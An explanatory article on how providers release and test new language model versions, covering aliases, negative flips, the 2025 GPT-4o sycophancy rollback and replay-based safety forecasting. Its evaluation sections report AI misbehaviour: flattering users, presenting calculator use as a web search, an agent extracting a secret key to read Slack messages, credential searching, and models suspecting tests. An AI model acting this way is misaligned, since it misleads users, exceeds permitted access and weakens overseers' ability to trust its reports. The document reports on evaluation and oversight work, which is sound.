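# New versions of deployed language models: how API providers release them and how users cope with changed behaviour

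## What counts as a new version of the same model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek run these models on their own machines and sell access through chat apps and through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Every few months a provider retrains a model, in whole or in part, and releases the result under the old name with a new number or date attached. The new version usually does better on average, but it can still break software, studies and habits built around the old one, which the provider will eventually switch off.

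A "new version" can be a network trained from scratch or an adjusted copy of the previous one. Answers can also change while the network stays the same, because many other parts of the system process the request and the response.

### From request to answer

When a program sends a question to a provider's API, safety classifiers, which are separate models that detect topics such as biological weapons, scan the request and may stop it. A router sends the request to a particular model on a particular group of machines. By this point the question is part of a longer text that begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions for the conversation. The provider writes these instructions for a chat app, while API customers mostly write their own. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network calculates a probability for every token that could come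 next. Sampling code picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, often hundreds of times, until the answer is complete. The details and order of these steps differ between providers.

The network is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set in two stages of training. Pretraining on large amounts of data produces the base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Post-training then turns the base model into a released version, using examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and scores for the model's own attempts (reinforcement learning). Serving infrastructure is everything around the weights that shapes an answer, such as routing, classifiers, sampling code and numerical precision.

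*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model, such as further post-training, from changes to the system around it, such as a rewritten system prompt or a new routing policy. A provider can make either kind of change without making the other. The paper also separates out differences between surfaces, since the same model can behave differently in a provider's chat app and in its API.

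The system prompt alone can change a model's behaviour considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the chat app's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, both in single questions and in longer conversations. API customers who leave out such instructions get the same weights without that improvement.

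Classifiers and routing can decide which model answers a request. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. At Fable 5's launch, when one of these safeguards flagged a request, Anthropic's chat apps passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. The API blocked the request by default and returned a reason. With Fable 5.2, most of the company's applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same page links to an announcement of changes to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms. A biologist could therefore have had a question blocked before that update and answered after it, although the model's name and weights had not changed.

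A change in numerical precision is harder to notice. Weights take up a lot of memory, so a company hosting a model may round them to shorter numbers, a step known as quantization. Rounding slightly changes the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. When two tokens were almost equally likely, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then builds on different text. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Together AI served gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, in a compact format called MXFP4, while another host, Groq, did not disclose what precision it used for the same weights. They class quantization as a change to the model, which is reasonable because it alters the weights. For the customer, though, it is like any other decision the host makes, because the model's name stays the same.

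### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed set of model weights served under its own identifier. An alias is a model name that the provider can point at a different snapshot without the user changing any code. Pinning means calling a model by its snapshot identifier, so a new release does not replace it.

A customer who pins a model identifier may still see small changes in behaviour. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says the company will not update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but warns that changes to the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. It gives such a change as the most likely explanation when a previously stable identifier starts to act differently.

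### New post-training on an old base

In the strictest sense, a new version of the same model is the same base model with new post-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released such a version on 31 July 2026, when it replaced the V4-Flash preview that had been on its API since 24 April with V4-Flash-0731. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the new version has the same architecture and size as the preview and "was only re-post-trained". The word "only" rules out a new round of pretraining, which could have replaced the weights while keeping the same architecture and size.

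Customers did not have to change anything, because the name deepseek-v4-flash now pointed to the new version. DeepSeek upgraded only the API, so its app and website did not change that day. The company reported a score of 82.7 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and said that the new Flash far exceeded the preview of V4-Pro, the other model in the family, on tests of this kind. That would be a large effect for post-training alone. However, DeepSeek ran at least the coding tests in its own software and at the highest effort setting, and it gave no scores for the Flash preview for comparison, so the entry does not show how much the retraining added.

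Six weeks later, on 10 September, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, the smallest model of a new architecture family, retired V4-Flash and temporarily routed requests for the old name to the new model. With no change to its code, a program that called deepseek-v4-flash throughout would have received the preview for 98 days, then the same base model with new post-training for 41 days, and then a model with a different architecture.

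### What lies between that and a new base

A provider can do more than redo the post-training without starting over: it can continue pretraining the existing base model, usually on more recent documents or on data chosen to strengthen a weak area, and then post-train the result. This is continued pretraining, which some people call mid-training. It can give the model knowledge of newer events without a full pretraining run. Whether the result is still "the same base" is partly a matter of taste. The weights have changed, but they started from the old ones, and outsiders sometimes argue past each other because they disagree on whether a refreshed base counts as new.

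Most providers that keep their weights private do not disclose which of these things they did. Even DeepSeek, which was clear about this in July, was vaguer in October. Its entry for V4.1-Flash-1017 lists shorter outputs and better scores, including a rise from 31.2 to 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but not which part of the model changed.

When providers don't say whether a new version uses the same base model as the last, outsiders guess. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and outsiders have argued over whether the three share a base. One person reasoned that providers ought to replace their bases often because the savings might quickly pay for the training. If GPT-5 costs $250 million a month to serve, and a new, smaller base would be 40% cheaper to run, switching would save $100 million in a single month, which might cover the training.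 This person had little confidence in the argument and no inside information.

The reply is that a deployed base model has already been through a lot of selection and tuning. A new one brings faults that post-training then has to remove, which takes staff time as well as computing time. On that view, a provider would pretrain about once a year and refresh the result in between. Based on their own experiment, one outsider suspected that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both use a refreshed base from the time of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and that GPT-5.2 is something different. The reply seems the better argument because the first argument leaves out most of the work that follows pretraining, but the reply doesn't establish what OpenAI did in these three cases.

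### Three Fables in five months

Anthropic's Fable models show how fast versions can follow one another. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, at intervals of 84 and 69 days. A team that needs six weeks to test a new version before adopting it would have finished testing Fable 5.1 about four weeks before 5.2 appeared. It could have taken longer, because Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists all three as active under separate identifiers, and none is due to retire before June 2027.

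Anthropic has not said in its accounts of the training that Fable 5.1 and 5.2 are revisions of Fable 5, though the numbering suggests it. The system cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both use the phrase "a new large language model" and describe pretraining followed by post-training, without linking the later model to the earlier one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) uses the phrase "the same underlying model", which means that Fable and Mythos share weights with each other, not that 5.2 shares a base with 5.1.

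The rest of the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a training data cutoff of January 2026, and *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026. The company also moved the date through which it considers the model's knowledge reliable by the same five months. Models get most of their knowledge of the world from pretraining, so Fable 5.1 probably involved more than a second round of post-training. Continued pretraining would explain the later dates. A new base model would too, although using data from June leaves at most three months for a full pretraining run and everything after it.

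A later edition of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the same knowledge date for 5.1 and 5.2. A shared base would explain this, but two separate bases could easily have the same date. The 5.2 models produce text up to 30% faster than their predecessors and cost 20% less per token, which could come from a smaller network or from better serving. Fable 5 and 5.1 use the same tokenizer, but this is weak evidence of a shared base because providers often keep a tokenizer through several generations of models. It is an open question whether Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are one model in the strict sense.

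### Better on average, and still broken

For a customer the ancestry of a version matters less than which of yesterday's working requests fail today. An average score cannot show this. Take an invented set of 500 test cases, run once on an old version and once on a new one:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old version right | 370 | 30 | 400 |
| Old version wrong | 45 | 55 | 100 |
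| Total | 415 | 85 | 500 |

The old version gets 400 of the 500 cases right (80%), and the new one gets 415 right (83%). A provider could truthfully announce a three-percentage-point improvement, even though the new version fails 30 cases that the old one got right. These failures are called negative flips. They make up 6% of all cases and 7.5% of those the old version got right.

The three-point gain comes only from the difference between the two groups that changed: 45 newly right minus 30 newly wrong is 15, and 15 out of 500 is 3%. Any other pair of numbers with the same difference gives the same headline. If the new version had fixed 15 cases and broken none, accuracy would have gone from 80% to 83%. If it had fixed all 100 of the old failures and broken 85 cases that used to work, accuracy would also have gone from 80% to 83%. Somebody who knows only the two averages cannot tell these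 situations apart. (Some flips would turn up even if one ran the old version twice, because sampling is partly random, and a careful comparison has to allow for that.)

On factual questions that the model had to answer from memory, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. The net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. A user who looked only at that score would conclude that hardly anything had changed, while one who relied on the model to decline when it did not know the answer would have noticed the change fairly soon.

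The importance of the 30 broken cases also depends on who is affected. If the cases are scattered over many users and tasks, most people will see an improvement and an occasional failure, but they may all belong to one customer. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes the move from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 as "mostly drop-in", with the same tokenizer, limits and per-token prices. It also lists a change to forced tool choice, a setting that makes the model call a tool, such as a database search, instead of leaving the decision to the model. Fable 5.1 returns an error for any request that uses this setting. If a company's software forces a tool call in every request, all its requests would fail as soon as it switched, however well the new model did on other customers' tests.

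## How a provider trains and tests an update

Providers test updates before releasing them, but some faults get past their checks and break requests that used to work. In May 2025 OpenAI described its own checks in unusual detail because it had just withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that its responses were geared too much towards pleasing users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists symptoms including flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

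### From candidate changes to rollout

In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI made five major updates to the version in ChatGPT, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training. Staff begin with many small adjustments, such as fresher data or a new way of scoring answers. They often test each one separately and then combine them in a single candidate model. Separate tests show which adjustment caused a gain or a fault, but not how the adjustments work together. Ten adjustments can be combined in more than a thousand ways, so nobody tests every combination, and the first model to contain all ten may well be the one the company hopes to release.

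In supervised fine-tuning, the first part of post-training, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. This teaches manner and format well, but it gives little protection against faults in the examples. If some of them came from an older model that was a little too agreeable, the new model will learn to be too agreeable as well.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight in the total score. Training can correct any behaviour that the signals penalise, but it will also strengthen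 bad behaviour if the weighted total rewards it.

New reward signals can make training reward flattery over candour, as an invented example shows. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The provider's main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. The update adds two signals, each with 20% of the total weight, which leaves 60% for the main reward. The first, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The second, which rewards answers that draw on the user's earlier chats, gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.6. The flattering answer now scores 0.66 in total and the candid one 0.64.

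| Reward used in training | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main reward and thumbs | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Main reward and earlier chats | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Training still favours the candid answer when either new signal is added alone, but it favours the flattering answer when both are added. A team that tested the two signals separately would therefore have approved each of them.

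OpenAI then runs offline evaluations on the candidate. These are fixed sets of test cases for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, which staff can run without involving users. They will reveal a drop in a skill they test, but will miss even a large change that nobody thought to measure.

Spot checks cover some of that gap. Experienced staff talk at length with the new model, a practice they informally call a "vibe check". They can notice a problem before anyone has named it or written a test for it. But a few people can hold only so many conversations, and it is hard to know how much weight to give their unease when the test scores are good.

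Safety evaluations could already block a launch in 2025, but they mostly looked for direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception too, though more to track progress than to decide on a release. Models that might be at the frontier were also tested for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red-teamed, which means people deliberately tried to make them misbehave. Because of the focus on malicious users, most of these tests had little chance of detecting flattery in answers to people who wanted honest advice.

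The last test before release is an A/B test. A small number of users get the candidate while the rest keep the old version, and OpenAI compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between two answers shown side by side, and how they use the product. Only this step involves ordinary users asking their own questions, and it can reveal that people dislike a model that did well on every benchmark. It is much worse at catching rare failures and answers that please people at the time but serve them badly later. The results are also averages, so they can hide a change that ruins one group's work.

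The provider then releases the model to all users, which exposes it to every kind of request at once. Problems that the small test missed may appear within hours, when everyone already has the new version.

### The GPT-4o update, day by day

The April 2025 update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory (which lets ChatGPT use earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also found that memory increased sycophancy in some cases, but found no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not publish the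 weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time, so its explanation is plausible but has not been tested by outsiders.

Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, the offline evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time and had research projects on related subjects such as emotional reliance, but none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. It had to weigh the vague concerns of a few testers against good evaluation results and positive signals from many users, and it decided to launch the update.

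Willison (2025), a developer, called this the biggest miss of the affair in a blog post named after OpenAI's, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. That seems right, and there was another reason to distrust the A/B test results. Among other things, the test measured thumbs-up ratings, which the new model had been trained to earn. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on that measure, even though the flattery made it a bad model. The test was therefore a poor check on this change, though it might have caught many other bad ones.

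OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday 25 April. Staff spent the next two days watching early usage, internal signals and feedback from users. By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which they could do quickly because it required no training. This reduced much of the harm but did not alter the model's weights.

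On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The full rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Users therefore had the new weights for up to five days, with a modified system prompt for the last day or two. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not actively announced it, and it later admitted that it had included too little information in its release notes.

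### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, improve its other evaluations, and sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

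The clearest progress is in the evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model, reacting to what it writes. OpenAI had introduced these tests shortly before its GPT-5.3 Instant model. A grader looks at every response instead of only the last one, which suits faults such as emotional reliance that may take many messages to develop. However, the card's section on baseline safety tests has no heading for sycophancy. OpenAI may well test for it internally, as it promised, but readers of that section can't tell how the model did.

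OpenAI is also fairly open in the card about what got worse. GPT-5.4 Thinking became slightly more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in the results of function calls. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, its score fell from 63.3% to 62.6%, and on the hard subset from 42.0% to 40.1%. On a third variant it rose from 94.5% to 96.6%. OpenAI adds that the model asks for much less context than GPT-5.2 did, which is a weakness when the user has left out something important. A company with a health app would learn far more from that remark than from the average scores. But OpenAI's promise also covered small updates to ChatGPT, and a system card for a major model doesn't show what happens with those.

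The evidence on blocking launches is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes new alignment evaluations that the model had to pass before it could be used more widely inside the company. OpenAI added them because of the risk that a very capable agent will ignore restrictions or deceive its users. It is less clear that an unpleasant personality would now stop a release. Outsiders cannot observe how much weight the company gives to testers' unease when it decides whether to launch, and the April decision depended on that weight.

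### Testing by replay

Many evaluation sets contain relatively few cases that the old version handled well, so they miss most negative flips. OpenAI, for example, built its "Challenging Prompts" tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Such a set can show whether a new version has fixed old faults, but it gives little indication of how often a fault occurs in ordinary use, because the cases were chosen for their difficulty.

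Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI tested it on recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking. Staff removed details that could identify the users, deleted the assistant's last response and had the new model write a replacement. Automatic graders then labelled the new responses for problems such as harassment or deception. From these labels, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. The estimate doesn't account for the classifiers and other safeguards that block some bad responses before they reach users.

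Because the conversations are a sample of real use, the share of bad responses is a forecast of the share after release. The company can later run the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the post-release rates used for comparison, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in the series retrospectively.

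OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, such as a forecast of 15 or about 7 in 100,000 when the true rate was 10. For disallowed-content categories whose actual rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons. The older test, Challenging Prompts, was correct in 7 of 13, about the same as chance.

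Replay did less well against a very simple baseline, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay's predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 categories on GPT-5.4, and Williams and colleagues found no evidence that they were better on average. Among the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least half, replay was closer for 8. This is encouraging, but nobody knows before release which categories will have changed.

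The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the mix of conversations were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the test environment. The environment explained most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the production system, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

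That result is fairly good news for OpenAI, which can improve its copy of the deployed system more easily than it can predict what users will ask next month. It also means a team can test the right weights on the right questions and still get a wrong forecast, because the test's serving infrastructure differs from that of the deployed system.

Models seldom recognise replay as a test, which is an advantage over conventional evaluations. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from an evaluation, it labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as evaluations, compared with almost all conventional evaluations. Conventional evaluations would therefore be much less likely to catch a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

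Replay would have had a reasonable chance of exposing the sycophancy problem of April 2025. The behaviour was common enough for people to notice within days, so a large sample of ordinary conversations would have contained plenty of it. The provider would still have needed a grader for sycophancy or an open-ended search that flagged it. Williams and colleagues run such a search, and in retrospect it would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release, but this is only one case and the fault was fairly frequent.

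Replay usually misses very rare faults. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Replay also generates a single response, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model and how the conversation would then change. And the old conversations may be a poor guide if new abilities lead people to use the model differently.

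The ChatGPT study offers little assurance to a software company whose API requests look nothing like ordinary chats, because it left out API and Enterprise traffic, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. The graders also looked for misbehaviour, so they would not count a polite, harmless but wrong answer to a billing question. The same method could find negative flips if a grader compared each new response with the old one it replaced, but OpenAI does not describe using it for that.

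### Replaying the work of agents

Conversations are relatively easy to replay because the model only has to write text. An agent that edits files and runs commands may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on the state of a system when the call is made. Letting an unreleased model repeat the task on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

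OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools. In a test on about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, this simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of some network services. Williams and colleagues then showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The forecasts showed more misaligned behaviour for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 in most categories, but OpenAI still released GPT-5.5, so a worse forecast doesn't automatically stop a launch.

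To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, complete the final turn of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor rated their actions from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. In one flagged case, a user had asked why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

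OpenAI reports that the total number of flags fell with Astra, but flags for searching for credentials became more common. A company that worries mainly about stolen passwords therefore has reason to check that category as well as the total.

The judge picked Astra's simulated work as the real one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was good but not perfect. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI removed every task where either model had voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol, so stated suspicion is unlikely to explain the improvement. This check can't rule out unstated suspicion, and the same card reports that Astra's written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

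People outside a company usually can't run replay on its private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post. The researchers instead tried WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat, which is still good enough for a rough idea of which faults are common. WildChat contains ordinary chats, so it is little help with agents.

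### Training a model to keep its predecessor's right answers

All of these tests look for damage after training, but a provider could also try to prevent negative flips during training. Research on this began with image classifiers, where negative flips proved surprisingly hard to prevent. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained the same network twice on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights. Both versions were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would break about 5.2% of cases without improving overall accuracy.

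Their remedy starts from distillation, a technique in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an older one. Plain distillation copies the old model's mistakes as well. Yan and colleagues' version, called focal distillation, imitates the old model more strongly on the training examples that it got right. In simplified form, training minimises this quantity:

**loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σᵢ [α + β · cᵢ] · D(newᵢ, oldᵢ)**

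The ordinary loss falls as the new model gives more probability to the correct answers. For each training example i, D measures how far apart the two models' outputs are, and cᵢ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The multiplier λ scales the whole penalty. With the paper's usual settings of α = 1 and β = 5, examples that the old model got right have a weight of 6, and the others have a weight of 1.

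The smaller weight is necessary. When the researchers set α to 0 and β to 1, so that the new model imitated only the old model's right answers, negative flips fell only from 6.44% to 5.25% of all images. The new model apparently has to learn the old one's general behaviour before it can reproduce its right answers. Too strong a penalty also failed. With β at 20, negative flips rose to 6.94% and the model made more errors overall.

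The cost depends on how much better the new model would otherwise have been. These are the paper's results for three updates of a small network called ResNet-18, using the variant of D that compares the models' raw scores:

| Update | Training | New model's errors | Negative flips |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Same network, trained again | Ordinary | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| | Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
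| Larger network | Ordinary | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| | Focal distillation | 26.53% | 2.92% |
| Larger network and more data | Ordinary | 23.81% | 3.56% |
| | Focal distillation | 27.90% | 2.44% |

When the new model was no better than the old one, the method removed almost two thirds of the negative flips with very little loss of accuracy. When the new model used a larger network, the method lost about 15% of the improvement, and when it was also trained on more data, about a third. In the last case, it prevented roughly 1.1 negative flips per 100 images but also lost nearly 5 corrections of the old model's mistakes. Few providers would accept that exchange for a general-purpose model, although a customer whose business depended on avoiding those flips might.

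Another approach averages the outputs of many separately trained models, because their individual quirks tend to cancel out. With 16 networks in both the old and the new version, Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips to 1.70% without raising the error rate, but every prediction then required running 16 networks. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) instead averages the weights of the new models into a single network. This reduced negative flips as much as averaging their outputs did, while requiring only one network per prediction.

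Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, applied the idea to language models. They studied companies that train a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a base model, for each task and have to retrain it when the base changes. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending for a short passage, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of all cases went from right to wrong.

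Their method trains the new adapter a second time with both versions as teachers. For each token in the training text, it moves the adapter's probabilities towards those of the new model if the adapter's top prediction is correct, and towards those of the old model if it isn't. On HellaSwag, this cut negative flips from 10.27% to 6.10% and raised accuracy to 79.53%.

An accuracy gain of more than six points is suspiciously large for a method meant to preserve old behaviour. The researchers suggest that the adapter combines the knowledge of both teachers, but it also received extra training on the task. A model that makes fewer errors will have fewer negative flips anyway, so the 40% figure probably overstates the effect of imitating the old model.

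The method worked best when the two versions were about equally good. On school mathematics problems, Microsoft's small Phi 1 model got 3.41% right and Phi 1.5 got 30.02%. For this update, Echterhoff and colleagues reduced negative flips by only 2%, and accuracy fell to 26.99%. On HellaSwag, the move from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 produced slightly more negative flips with their method than without it. They left out updates that change the tokenizer, where token-by-token comparison no longer works.

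More recent work has not produced a method that clearly solves the problem for large language models. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a training method meant to preserve the right answer's lead over other answers, including when an update adds new categories. It reports fewer negative flips with the same or better accuracy, but its tests are on image classifiers. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the answers that language models got right before a stage of training and wrong after it. Post-training a base model caused low to moderate losses and larger gains in mathematics and logic. Further post-training of a model that could already follow instructions had small effects with little data and mixed effects with more. Merging models did not reliably prevent the losses, so the benefits of averaging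 seen in smaller models may not carry over.

No large provider seems to have said that it trains its commercial language models to avoid negative flips. The main papers come from researchers at Amazon and Apple, so those companies know about the problem. OpenAI's description of its reward signals doesn't mention one for agreeing with the previous version where that version was right. The nearest thing in the Astra card is a regression test, in which OpenAI reran prompts that had got around the safety training of earlier models. The test protects against the return of known faults, but it doesn't train the model to preserve its predecessor's correct answers.

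This is understandable. The penalty does the most harm when the new model is much better than the old one, which is when a provider most wants to release it. Many requests have thousands of acceptable answers, so imitating the old wording would hold the new model back without making it more correct. The provider also doesn't know which old answers its customers' software depends on. These methods seem better suited to small, frequent updates, because the two versions are closer in ability and users have less improvement to lose.

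A provider or customer can also leave the new model as it is and send risky requests back to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that an answer had gone from right to wrong. They compared successive versions of open-weight models such as Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new model's confidence was the best signal on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, measuring how differently the two versions rated the same text helped more often. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

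A related method lets the system decline to answer instead of switching models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) sets the threshold for declining by counting how many originally correct answers a threshold would discard on separate test images.

The fallback that Sheng and Lu tested is only a proof of concept. Their signals require access to the models' internal numbers, which customers of a closed API don't have. Comparing two versions on every request also requires running both, so the old one has to remain available.

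## Model names, aliases and retirement dates

Customers can send risky requests back to an old version only while the provider still runs it and they have a name that reaches it. Providers' rules for both vary a lot. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 always refers to the same model, whereas DeepSeek's deepseek-chat referred to eleven different models in a little over two years. One company can also stop offering a model many months before another does.

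### Which names stay put

Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model ID, whether or not the ID contains a date. Before the 4.6 generation, IDs ended in a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the API also accepted the alias claude-sonnet-4-5, which pointed to the most recent snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic then dropped the date, so the newer ID claude-sonnet-4-6 identifies a fixed snapshot even though it has the same format as the old aliases. Anthropic calls the belief that it moves to newer models "a common misconception".

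OpenAI sells dated snapshots, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, alongside shorter names like gpt-4o that point to one of them. It also offers chat-latest, which points to the model currently used in ChatGPT, but recommends other models for production. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, six to nine weeks apart. Confusingly, OpenAI calls chat-latest a "snapshot" in these entries, although the model behind the name is meant to change.

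OpenAI's newest models have names without dates, such as gpt-6-sol, but their launch entries do not include a promise like Anthropic's.

Google openly changes which model gemini-flash-latest refers to. It pointed the name at gemini-3-flash-preview on 21 January 2026 and at gemini-3.5-flash on 19 May. In January it also switched gemini-pro-latest to gemini-3-pro-preview, so people who had asked for the latest Pro model began to receive a preview. Google withdrew that preview on 9 March, 11 days after announcing the date, and redirected requests for it to gemini-3.1-pro-preview.

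Even a model name that includes a date can be redirected to another model. In June 2025 Google pointed gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 to the stable gemini-2.5-pro, so developers who had pinned the May preview received a different model.

The longest record of a moving name belongs to deepseek-chat. DeepSeek lists ten releases under it between May 2024 and December 2025:

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | Days until the next change |
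|---|---|---:|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | 42 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 69 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 96 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 16 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 88 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 150 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 32 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 7 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 63 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 144 |

On 24 April 2026 the name moved once more, to V4-Flash, and DeepSeek announced that it would discontinue the name on 24 July.

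Many of these changes helped. In DeepSeek's tests of the first release, the share of responses that software could read as JSON, a common data format, rose from 78% to 85%. Other changes were a matter of taste. V3-0324 brought the model's Chinese writing closer to the style of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, a change that customers with their own house style may not have wanted. DeepSeek replaced V2.5-1210 and V3.1-Terminus less than a month after releasing them, so a team that needed a month to test each release would not have finished in time.

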